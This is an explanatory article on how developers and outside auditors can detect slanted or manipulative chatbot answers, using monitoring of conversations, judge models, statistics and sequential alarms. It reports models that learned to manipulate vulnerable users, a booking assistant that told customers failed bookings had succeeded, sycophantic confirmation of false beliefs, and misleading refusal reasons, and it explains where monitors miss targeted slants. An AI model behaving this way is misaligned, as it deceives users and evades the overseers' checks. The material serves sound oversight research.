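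A developer can reduce the problem by separating counting from publication. A program inside a secure system can fill in the fields for every sampled conversation and count signed errors, even in small groups. Analysts outside that system would see only totals large enough to protect individuals, which might take several weeks of data to reach.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it already skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Clio once found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a spam operation, which Anthropic shut down. That pattern was in the users' requests, though, and nobody appears to have published a similar search for a slant in Claude's replies.

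### What a study of 1.5 million conversations measured

The closest published work, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks for harm to users' judgement. It applies Clio's method, with newer models, to 1,499,397 randomly chosen consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The paper defines people as disempowered in a situation if they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so the study mostly measures the potential for these harms.

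The researchers first used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to remove conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 conversations for three kinds of harm, from none to severe. The kind closest to misinformation, "reality distortion potential", is rated moderate if, for example, the model supports a questionable belief or gives biased information, and severe if the model confirms a delusion or presents something fabricated as fact.

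Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. In 0.048 percent of conversations, there were also signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on it. Some users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. The researchers regard the second figure as a lower bound, because people may act on a false belief without telling the chatbot.

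To validate the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 matched the person's rating in 74 percent of cases and was within one level in 96 percent. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the screening model wrongly removed about 12 percent of those that the full system rated moderate or severe, so the published rates could be somewhat too low. They could also be too high, because the 50 conversations were chosen to include many severe cases and therefore provide little evidence of how often Opus 4.5 flags harmless ones.

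These rates don't measure a coordinated slant, because the rating scale records how badly a conversation distorts reality but not which side benefits. One chatbot might confirm a user's belief that her neighbours are spying on her and another user's belief that he is a prophet. A second chatbot might tell both users the same lie about an election. The two chatbots would score equally badly, although only the second could be running a campaign.

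Sharma and colleagues examined descriptions of 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion. Their findings suggest that agreement caused most of the distortion. The most common mechanism was flattering confirmation of what the user already believed, and outright fabrication was rare. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it. A search for false beliefs in real conversations will therefore find many cases like these. Without a record of who raised each claim, an analyst could easily mistake them for a campaign or overlook a campaign among them.

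The study could also have missed a slant. It used a model to screen for signs of disempowerment, and a short, calm answer to a factual question shows few of them. Opus 4.5 also had to rely on its own knowledge to recognise falsehoods, so it might have missed any that the Claude models share. Someone with access to the conversations could still build on the method by recording which side each claim favours and who raised it, then checking whether the distortions on any topic tend to favour one side.

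The study also shows why a user's reaction is a poor measure of accuracy. Among conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. People who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain. A correction or a request for sources is more informative, because it shows the user doubted the answer.

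### Slants that reach only some users

Srivastav and colleagues warn that manipulative behaviour may appear only with certain wordings, or come and go when someone repeats the same prompt. It may also depend on who is asking. Williams, Carroll and colleagues describe the model mentioned earlier, which subtly steered its advice to users who seemed vulnerable, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Their experiment shows how training could produce such behaviour without anyone intending it. They trained small models on approval ratings from simulated users in four settings, including a therapy chatbot and a booking assistant.

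In the therapy setting, most simulated users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Even when that minority was only 2 percent of users, the model learned to identify them from the information it had about them, and it encouraged their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original, presumably because the tests did not include the cues that triggered the behaviour.

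The users were simulated, and their backgrounds made the two groups fairly easy to tell apart, although the effect persisted when the researchers removed direct statements that the minority were gullible. The model encouraged whatever the user already wanted to do, so it wasn't running a campaign. In the political setting, it learned to agree with any view, however extreme. But the experiment shows that good behaviour towards 98 percent of users is weak evidence of how a model treats the other 2 percent. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers may need to inspect the model's answers to conversations like those it trained on, which outsiders usually don't have.

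The record should include tool results as well as the text of the conversation. The booking assistant, for example, learned to tell customers that failed bookings had succeeded. Customers could not see the error messages and tended to give good ratings. An analyst who had only the text would also be misled.

A slant aimed at a small group of users almost disappears in an average over all users. If a model slants 10 percent of its answers to 2 percent of its users, and those users ask as many questions as everyone else, only 0.2 percent of all answers carry the slant. Suppose ordinary errors also favour side A in 1 percent of all answers and side B in another 1 percent. A random sample of 10,000 answers would then contain roughly 20 slanted answers, 100 ordinary errors in favour of side A and 100 in favour of side B.

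| Users | Answers | Errors favouring side A | Errors favouring side B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted group | 200 | 22 | 2 |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 98 | 98 |
| Total | 10,000 | 120 | 100 |

If errors were equally likely to favor either side, a gap at least this large in the total would occur about 20 percent of the time, while a split of 22 to 2 or worse, in either direction, would occur in the targeted group about 4 times in 100,000. The harm can still matter when the average is low. If 10 million people each ask one question and one reader in ten is persuadable, the slant changes 2,000 minds, twice the limit in the earlier example of a monitor's target.

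The developer usually won't know in advance which group to examine. But a model can target people only on the basis of information it receives, such as the user's language, saved notes, the system prompt and what the user writes. Those are the best features for defining groups, and using them doesn't require the analyst to know anyone's name or address. Sharma and colleagues also rated how vulnerable users seemed, how dependent they were on the chatbot and how far they treated it as an authority. An analyst could compare signed errors across these ratings.

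The groups should be broad enough to protect privacy and to contain a useful number of errors. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, so a random sample of 10,000 would include only about 33 such conversations, while the full 1.5 million included about 5,000. As with topics, testing many groups increases the risk of a false alarm.

### Sampling, retention and missing conversations

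The way an analyst samples conversations affects what the percentages mean. Tamkin and colleagues sampled in two ways. In one, they picked the model's replies at random and kept at most one per conversation, which made long conversations more likely to be included. In the other, they gave every conversation an equal chance. Neither method measures how many people a slant reaches, because someone who starts 50 conversations a week has 50 chances of being included. To estimate that number, the analyst should pick accounts at random and then take one conversation from each.

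A random sample also contains mostly unrelated material. Web and mobile app development alone made up more than 10 percent of the conversations that Tamkin and colleagues sampled in October 2024. To get 1,000 conversations from a group that accounts for 2 percent of the total, an analyst would need to sample about 50,000 at random. She can instead take more conversations from small groups and sensitive topics, provided she gives them less weight when calculating overall rates. Before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about politics and voting, then ran Clio on them. Its staff were looking for harmful uses of Claude, but an analyst could use the same selection to check Claude's own claims.

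Conversations from a single week in December can't reveal a slant that appears only before an election. Looking further back is difficult because developers delete conversations, often for good reasons. Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues compared the months from late 2024 to late 2025 using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, which Anthropic keeps longer. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, but the researchers could not tell whether the models had changed or different people had started giving ratings.

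A developer could delete the conversations on schedule and keep only the coded fields. That would expose much less about users and still let analysts compare one model version with the next, but they could not search old conversations for a kind of slant they had not thought to record. With the standard wording of each claim, someone who learns of a new falsehood could at least check when the model first repeated it.

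Some conversations never enter the record. The published Clio results cover only the free and Pro versions of Claude and exclude business customers, including companies that build products on Claude. For safety investigations, Anthropic also runs Clio on some of the traffic from those products, but it excludes certain customers, such as trusted organisations whose contracts forbid it to retain their data. Operators write their own system prompts, so a slant that an operator introduces may exist only in conversations the developer doesn't examine. In that case the operator would have to keep the record, and it has no reason to if it introduced the slant on purpose.

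The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may see none of the conversations people have with it. For example, a newspaper that runs a DeepSeek model on its own servers need not send any conversations to DeepSeek. The newspaper could also have trained the model further, in which case even a complete record of conversations with DeepSeek's own chatbot would not show what the newspaper's readers are being told.

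## Deciding when a pattern justifies an alarm

A popular chatbot has more conversations than people can read, so a developer looking for a slant will normally have a judge model flag the suspicious ones. When misleading answers are rare, most flags will be wrong, so the developer has to decide how many flags, and in what pattern, justify acting. Srivastav and colleagues provide the most detailed figures on the errors judges make at this task.

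### How often judge models are wrong

Srivastav and colleagues distinguish ten categories of hidden intention: strategic vagueness, unjustified claims of authority, excessive refusals on safety grounds, invented consensus, unsafe computer code, commercial manipulation, political manipulation, selective agreement with what a user already believes, emotional manipulation, and disinformation and bias. To test detectors on answers with known labels, they had two small open models show one of these behaviours on a chosen subject and answer normally otherwise. In the disinformation category, for example, the models made false claims about China in one setting and about Russia in another. This produced 400 answers per category, half of them manipulative. Three people checked a tenth of the labels, and their majority verdict matched the intended label in 87.5 to 100 percent of cases, depending on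 the category.

The simplest detectors were small classifiers trained on examples. They worked well on the subjects they were trained on, but in several categories they failed almost completely when the same behaviour appeared on a new subject. They also flagged harmless answers that used similar vocabulary.

Judge models don't need this training. The researchers either told the judge which category to look for or asked only whether the answer contained any hidden intention. The table shows averages over the ten categories for five of the judges.

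| Judge model | Innocent answers flagged, category named | Manipulative answers missed, category named | Innocent answers flagged, no category named | Manipulative answers missed, no category named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 8% | 15% | 4% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% |

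Without a named category, o3 missed more than half of the manipulative answers, and Claude Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of the innocent ones. GPT-5.4, the newest judge in the study, flagged fewer innocent answers than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulative ones. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all ten definitions at once, its miss rate fell to 18 percent, but its false-positive rate rose to 21 percent.

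A developer searching for an unknown campaign is in the same position as the judge that was given no named category. The developer's task would be even harder than the judge's, because the manipulation in the test was overt and each conversation was one question and one answer.

### Why most flags are false

Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really contain the behaviour. It depends on the prevalence as well as on the judge:

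precision = (1 − miss rate) × prevalence / [(1 − miss rate) × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose that GPT-5.4 judges 10,000 conversations, that 1 percent of them are manipulative, and that it makes errors at the rates in the table for no named category. It flags 73 of the 100 manipulative conversations and 990 of the other 9,900. Only 73 of the 1,063 flags are correct, so the precision is about 7 percent.

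| Prevalence | Manipulative conversations flagged, per 10,000 | Innocent conversations flagged, per 10,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,650 | 500 | 88% |
| 10% | 730 | 900 | 45% |
| 1% | 73 | 990 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 999 | 0.7% |

The same judge that looks good in a test where half of the answers are manipulative is nearly useless for picking out single conversations when one in a thousand is manipulative. For half of its flags to be correct at that prevalence, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 10 percent to about 0.07 percent.

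These averages combine categories with very different error rates. On disinformation, GPT-5.4 missed 6 percent of the manipulative answers and flagged 1.5 percent of the innocent ones, even without a named category. At those rates, precision would be 39 percent if 1 percent of answers were manipulative and 6 percent if 0.1 percent were. However, the 1.5 percent comes from three flags in 200 innocent answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.3 percent. GPT-5.4 missed more than 99 percent of the strategically vague answers, so it would flag almost none of the answers in a campaign that relied on evasion.

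Srivastav and colleagues conclude that bans on manipulative AI, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, are difficult to enforce with current detection methods. Their conclusion is convincing if a regulator has to prove manipulation in a single conversation. But audits across many interactions, which they leave for future work, can detect a slant with a much weaker judge.

### Comparing groups of conversations

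A developer can tell that a group contains too many flags without knowing which of them are correct. If none of the conversations in a group are manipulative, GPT-5.4 flags 10.0 percent of them. If 1 percent are, the flag rate is

0.01 × 0.73 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.1063, or 10.63 percent.

The developer can look for this difference between a suspect topic and a matched control. The number of conversations it needs follows from how much the two flag rates vary by chance. If there are n conversations in each group, the variance of the difference between the flag rates p₁ and p₂ is [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n, and the square root of this is the standard error. A difference counts as significant at the 5 percent level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80 percent chance of exceeding that limit, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving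 for n gives

n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With flag rates of 0.10 and 0.1063, this is 7.85 × 0.185 / 0.0063², or about 36,600 conversations per group.

A developer that tests 10,000 topics at the 5 percent level should expect about 500 false alarms even if the model is perfectly even-handed. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of topics. The chance of even one false alarm across all the topics is then at most 5 percent. The developer now tests each topic at the 0.0005 percent level, which raises the alarm threshold from 1.96 to 4.56 standard errors. The factor 2.80² becomes 5.41², and the required sample grows to about 136,000 per group.

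| Judge's error rates | Prevalence | Per group, one topic | Per group, corrected for 10,000 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, average of all categories | 1% | 36,600 | 136,000 |
| GPT-5.4, average of all categories | 0.1% | 3.6 million | 13.3 million |
| GPT-5.4, disinformation only | 1% | 3,500 | 13,100 |
| GPT-5.4, disinformation only | 0.1% | 280,000 | 1.0 million |

Testing 10,000 topics instead of one requires a sample less than four times as large. Detecting a slant that is ten times rarer requires a sample 80 to 100 times as large, because halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the required sample. A better judge therefore helps a lot, and a developer that knows what kind of falsehood it is looking for should tell the judge.

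At 136,000 conversations per topic, covering 10,000 topics still requires judging 1.36 billion conversations, plus the controls. Many topics will never have 136,000 conversations. For those, the developer can pool related topics, collect conversations over several months, or accept that it will detect only larger slants.

### When the judge treats two groups differently

The comparison assumes that the judge wrongly flags conversations at the same rate in both groups. Suppose there is no campaign, but the judge wrongly flags 10.0 percent of conversations about Japanese politics and 10.6 percent of those about Taiwanese politics. The developer would see almost the same signal that a campaign in 1 percent of conversations would produce. A larger sample would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

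Differences of this size are very likely. Srivastav and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same general instructions for every category, and its false-positive rate on innocent answers ranged from zero in one category to 26.5 percent in another.

The usual remedy is calibration, in which people label a sample of conversations to find out how often the judge is wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In terms of flags, it is

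prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-positive rate)

For the suspect group, this gives (0.1063 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.27 − 0.10) = 0.01, the correct 1 percent. Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the judged sample and the human-labelled one. They recommend labelling a small pilot sample first, then dividing the remaining labels between manipulative and innocent conversations to make the interval as short as possible. When manipulation is rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, so most of the labels should go to innocent conversations.

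Even so, calibration may not be precise enough. If people label 1,000 innocent conversations, they can estimate a false-positive rate of 10 percent to within about 1.9 points. Dividing by 0.63 gives an uncertainty of 3 points in the prevalence, which is too large to detect a slant in 1 percent of conversations. Detecting a 0.63-point difference in the judge's false-positive rate between two groups takes 36,600 conversations per group, as before, but now people have to label them all.

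Having people read only flagged conversations takes much less work. If the slant is real, about 7 in every 100 flags in the suspect group are correct, while in a clean control group none are. By the formula above, reviewing roughly 110 flags from each group would be enough to detect that difference. If the judge merely flags one topic more readily, the reviewers will find no more real cases there than in the control. This method works well for false statements that people can check, but less well for answers that mislead by selecting true facts.

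Reviewers also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that errors in the human labels carry over into the estimates of the judge's error rates. If reviewers know which topic is under suspicion, they may confirm more doubtful flags there, so the developer should mix flags from that topic with the others and not tell reviewers which topic is suspected.

Calibrating the judge on one group and applying the result to another can be worse than not calibrating. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, rated it 12.7 points less accurate. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same calibration data, Gemma appeared 33 points less accurate, and the confidence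 interval excluded zero.

The judge, Mistral Large, was much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as one minus the sum of its two error rates, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Calibrating the judge separately for each model and using a different correction method put Gemma back ahead, which was the correct ranking, but exaggerated its lead to about 15 points. Fiedler advises reporting the judge's quality for each group and how much it differs between groups, and weakening the claim if the quality is low or the difference is large.

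The comparison is safer within a single topic, because the subject and vocabulary stay the same. For example, a developer can compare flagged claims that favour Beijing with flagged claims that favour Taipei in the same set of conversations. The judge's mistakes cancel out if it wrongly flags claims on both sides equally often, but not if it is biased towards one side. The developer can check for this bias by giving the judge invented answers that differ only in the countries' names. Fiedler's two models answered the same questions, so keeping the topic constant is not enough by itself.

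### Monitoring continuously

The sample sizes above are for a single test on a fixed sample, but new conversations arrive every day, and the developer will want to check them regularly. If it tests each week's conversations at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 percent.

A running score avoids this problem. It starts at 1. The developer multiplies it by 1.3 each time graders find an error that favours the suspected side, and by 0.7 each time they find one that favours the other side. The developer raises an alarm if the score reaches 1,000.

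If errors are equally likely to favour either side, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who repeatedly bets 30 percent of what he has on a fair coin. On average, he neither gains nor loses. If he starts with $1, his chance of ever reaching $1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. If the chance were higher, he could stop on reaching $1,000 and end up with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

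This result is called Ville's inequality. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) states the general form, in which an alarm threshold of 1/α gives a false-alarm probability of at most α, however long monitoring continues. Here, α is 0.1 percent.

The multipliers come from comparing two hypotheses. If the errors really split 65 to 35, an error in favour of the suspected side is 0.65 / 0.50 = 1.3 times as likely as it would be under an even split, and an error against it is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7 times as likely. *SLICE* (2026) cites a theorem that no other multipliers make the logarithm of the score grow faster on average when the hypothesis behind them is true. With a 65-to-35 split, the logarithm grows by

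0.65 × ln 1.3 + 0.35 × ln 0.7 = 0.0457

per error. Since ln 1,000 is 6.91, the alarm takes about 6.91 / 0.0457, or roughly 150 errors. The number varies a lot, with a standard deviation of about 80. If 2 percent of a chatbot's claims on the topic are false, graders have to check about 7,500 claims to find 150 errors.

The multipliers should match the smallest slant that the developer wants to catch. With multipliers of 1.3 and 0.7, a 60-to-40 split takes about 470 errors to detect. A 55-to-45 split will probably never trigger the alarm, because the score tends to shrink unless at least 57.6 percent of errors favour the suspected side. Multipliers of 1.1 and 0.9 would detect a 55-to-45 split after about 1,400 errors, but they are slower to detect larger slants and would need about 275 errors for a 65-to-35 split. A developer can run both scores and raise an alarm when their average reaches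 1,000, since the average of two fair bets is also a fair bet.

A more serious difficulty is that honest errors may not split evenly. If the matched control shows a 60-to-40 split, a chatbot that makes only honest errors would trigger the alarm after about 470 of them. The developer should instead compare 65 percent with 60 percent, which gives multipliers of 0.65 / 0.60 = 1.083 and 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875. Detecting a 65-to-35 split then takes about 1,300 errors instead of 150. The guarantee holds only if the control's true split is no more lopsided than 60 to 40, so the developer should set the baseline near the upper end of its estimate.

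An alarm threshold of 1/α is somewhat stricter than it needs to be. According to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), a test that permits 5 percent false alarms might produce only 3.2 percent. If the developer decides in advance when to stop monitoring, it can sometimes use a lower threshold and detect a slant sooner, but the limit on false alarms may no longer hold if it continues past that date. The lower threshold could therefore suit a monitor that runs only until an election, but not a permanent one.

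### Published monitoring systems

Several published systems work on the same principle. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) monitors machine-learning models after release. It compares each new observation with a reference sample and calculates how unusual it is, as a number between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, these numbers are spread evenly over that range. The system bets against an even spread, and its score grows when the bets succeed. If the alarm is set to go off at a score of c, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1/c however long the monitoring runs, as in the example above.

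WATCH also computes a second score from the inputs alone. If both scores rise, the inputs have changed too much for the system to adapt. If only the main score rises, the relationship between the inputs and the correct results has probably changed. A chatbot's developer could make a similar distinction, and suspect a campaign if the chatbot gives more slanted answers to the same questions about Taiwan, but not if users only ask more questions about it.

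On a medical spending dataset, WATCH detected a harmful change after about 115 observations on average, compared with about 475 to 540 for an earlier method that tracked errors directly. However, Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on tables and images for which the correct answers were available, and grading a chatbot's claims takes much longer. *CELEUS* (2026) applies Ville's inequality to language models, but it evaluates them on a fixed pool of items rather than monitoring real conversations.

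A running score also reacts slowly to a slant that starts late. While the errors split evenly, a score with multipliers of 1.3 and 0.7 tends to shrink, and after 100 errors it is typically below 0.01. If a campaign begins then, the alarm takes about 250 more errors to go off, instead of the 150 it would take if the campaign had run from the start. If the campaign begins after 1,000 evenly split errors, the alarm takes nearly 1,200 more.

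Prinster and colleagues address this with the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which in effect starts a new score at every observation and adds up all the scores, so a campaign that begins late still has a fresh score. The guarantee is weaker because a false alarm will eventually happen, but on average it takes at least as many observations as the threshold. They set this average at 20,000 in their experiments. By the same arithmetic as before, a chatbot monitor with a threshold of 20,000 would detect a 65-to-35 split after roughly 200 errors, regardless of when the split began.

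### Conversations that are not independent

Repeating a single falsehood can be enough to trigger an alarm based on a running score. If a false story about a Taiwanese petition appears on a website and the chatbot repeats it to 27 users in a row, the score rises to 1.3²⁷, or about 1,190, and triggers the alarm.

The developer can avoid this by multiplying the score only the first time a false claim appears. Recording claims in a standard form makes this possible. The alarm then requires about 150 different falsehoods, so a campaign built on a few would not trigger it. It therefore makes sense to also keep a list of the most repeated false claims and examine each one. The number of repetitions still matters for estimating how many people a slant reaches.

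Conversations with the same user also tend to be alike. If a sample contains m conversations per user, and the results of any two conversations with the same user have a correlation of r, the required sample grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1) × r. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so a required sample of 36,600 conversations grows to about 53,000. Sampling one conversation per account removes this problem, but news can still lead thousands of unconnected people to ask the same question on the same day.

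These dependencies are easy to underestimate. The first four versions of the WATCH paper claimed a guarantee that did not hold in general, because the theory omitted a condition needed to make successive results independent. Prinster and colleagues later published a counterexample with three observations and added the condition. Their practical method already met this condition, so the experiments were unaffected.

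*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines how much such guarantees are worth when the monitored system produces its own scores. A developer that uses a model to grade its own answers should consider the same question, because an update could change the answers and the grading together, and the scores might not change.

### Topics chosen after seeing the data

Suppose an analyst looks through September's conversations, notices that errors about a Taiwanese petition strongly favour Beijing, and tests that topic on the same conversations. She will probably get a significant result even if the chatbot is unbiased, because she picked the topic for its lopsided errors. She can't judge the result as if she had tested only one topic, because she has in effect looked at thousands. She should define the topic precisely and test it on October's conversations.

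*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) addresses this problem with JANUS, a method that looks for kinds of question that a model gets wrong unusually often. JANUS divides the questions into two sets. In the first, it compares each apparent pattern with decoys made by randomly shuffling the labels, and keeps the patterns that stand out. It then reports a pattern only if the difference goes in the same direction in the second set and is at least ten points.

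To measure false reports, the researchers shuffled the errors so that no real patterns remained. In the worst of three test settings, the first step selected at least one pattern in 23 percent of runs, and the second step reduced this to 8.5 percent. When the researchers replaced the first step with a standard alternative, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, and kept the second, at most 1.6 percent of runs produced confirmed false patterns.

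The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among all findings, rather than the chance of making any false finding. It ranks the topics by p-value, from smallest to largest. If the analyst tests 10,000 topics and accepts 10 percent false findings, the 20th topic must have a p-value of at most 20 / 10,000 × 0.10 = 0.0002. If it is the last topic to meet its limit, she keeps all 20 and should expect about two of them to be false. That error rate is acceptable for a list of topics to investigate, but too high for a public accusation.

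Confirming a pattern on fresh data also takes fewer conversations, about 70,000 per group instead of 136,000, because she has to correct for only 20 topics instead of 10,000. The first search must still be sensitive enough to find the right topics. In simulations with 115 to 160 questions, Repantis and colleagues confirmed a real 15-percentage-point difference less than 10% of the time. A search that finds nothing in a small sample is therefore very weak evidence that a model is even-handed.

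### Changes to the model or the judge

A model update can introduce a slant or remove one, so the developer should start a new running score with each version. Each new score adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 updates a year and a threshold of 1,000, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is at most about 2 percent per topic. The old score is still useful, because a slant that comes from retrieved web pages or an operator's system prompt may persist through the update.

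The developer can also test a new version before releasing it. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a sequential test that gives the same prompts to a baseline model and a second model and scores both answers for a chosen behaviour. The test keeps a running bet that the scores differ, and raises an alarm when the winnings reach 1/α. The developer can set a tolerance so that small, harmless differences don't count. A test for slant would need a score that records which side each answer favours. The test detects only changes in behaviour, so it would miss a slant that both versions share.

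During a gradual release, the developer can assign users to the old or new version at random. The two groups will ask similar questions in the same week, so they are better matched than almost any pair of topics. The judge may still grade the two versions' answers differently, as in Fiedler's example.

A change of judge can also be mistaken for a change in the chatbot. If a new judge flags 10.6 percent of innocent conversations instead of 10.0 percent, every topic will seem to have developed a slant on the day of the switch. Before switching judges, the developer should run both on the same stored conversations. Any later comparison should use the new judge for both sides.

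### From review to withdrawal

The probability that an alarm at 1,000 reflects a real slant depends on how common slanted topics are, which is the same precision problem that arises with conversations. If the only two possibilities are an even split and a 65-to-35 split, the evidence multiplies the odds of the 65-to-35 split by the running score. If only one topic in 10,000 has that split, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and a score of 1,000 raises them to about 1 to 10. That is a probability of about 9 percent, not 99.9 percent.

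It therefore makes sense to have several thresholds, with stronger responses at the higher ones. The table shows one possible scheme for a developer that monitors 10,000 topics.

| Score | Errors needed for a 65-to-35 split | Expected false alarms if all 10,000 topics are unbiased | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 65 | At most 500 | A person reads a sample of the errors |
| 1,000 | About 150 | At most 10 | Analysts test new conversations against a matched control |
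| 10 million | About 350 | At most 0.001 | The developer restricts the affected feature while it investigates |

The highest threshold applies a Bonferroni correction to the running score, multiplying 1,000 by the 10,000 topics to get 10 million. Reaching it takes only about 200 more errors than reaching 1,000. Those errors could accumulate quickly on a popular topic, so the developer has little reason to take drastic action when the score has only reached 1,000. On an obscure topic they could take months, and the developer may have to rely on human review instead.

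The choice should also depend on how easily the developer can reverse the action. The developer can block one unreliable website or restore last week's system prompt with little disruption, so moderate evidence may justify either step, especially shortly before an election. Withdrawing a model disrupts everyone who uses it. Before doing that, the developer should make sure that people have confirmed the slant by reading the answers, that it remains after comparison with a good control, and that smaller changes cannot fix it.

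The slant should also be large enough to matter. Given enough errors, even a trivial slant will produce a very high score, so the developer should separately estimate how many people's views it could change. The developer should immediately correct any false claim that puts people in danger, whether or not it belongs to a pattern.

Developers do sometimes withdraw a model because of how it treats its users, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o version that praised hugging a cactus. Anyone could see what was wrong with that answer, but when a slant is visible only in statistics, people inside the company can always argue that the control was poor or the judge unreliable, and sometimes they will be right. If the developer writes down its thresholds, controls and responses before monitoring starts, it will be harder for anyone to change the standard once the results are in.

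## Auditing a model from outside the company

Researchers, journalists and regulators usually can't read a chatbot's conversations with its users, but they can ask the model a fixed set of questions on a schedule, keep every answer and compare them over time. This can show that the model's answers on a subject have changed, though it rarely shows why.

### AI Watchman

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, AI Watchman, which covers 421 social issues. The researchers took 401 from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They collected up to ten Wikipedia pages per topic, for a total of 3,121, and used the same version of each page throughout so that later edits could not affect the results.

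Every two weeks, AI Watchman prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat the text of these pages. DeepSeek also receives a Chinese translation. Once a week, the system runs the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that checks text for violence, sexual content and other restricted material. Encyclopedia articles should rarely break a content rule, so a pattern of refusals may reveal how a company treats a subject.

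AI Watchman counts a response as a refusal if the model returns an error code or uses a phrase from a list the researchers compiled, such as "I can't repeat".

| System | Share of all pages refused or flagged | Share of pages on sensitive Chinese topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
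| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

Models' stated reasons for refusing are unreliable. GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text 69.8 percent of the time, even though AI Watchman had started retrying such pages in shortened form. One refusal stated that a page on the persecution of Uyghurs was too long to repeat, but the model had repeated more than 380 longer pages.

The refusal count also omits the responses most relevant to a campaign. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat a text about Taiwan in four of the five languages tested. In April, it answered the same kind of request with a different text, which called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". Dai and colleagues analyse such substitutions separately from refusals, so a falling refusal rate could mean that a model has become more open, or that it has begun to replace what the user asked for with a government's position.

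The system found two changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent, and GPT-4.1's reached 30 percent a week later. Each topic has at most ten pages, so the rise on Israel reflects at most four pages and GPT-5's rise on abortion at most two.

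AI Watchman sends each page only once per round, so the researchers ran some pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12 times. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the scheduled runs had never recorded a refusal of that page. The researchers conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased. However, nobody had run these pages 100 times in August, so the repeats are better evidence of how GPT-4.1 behaved in September than of a change. A model that refuses a page three times in four will still go two rounds in a row without refusing it about 6 percent of the time.

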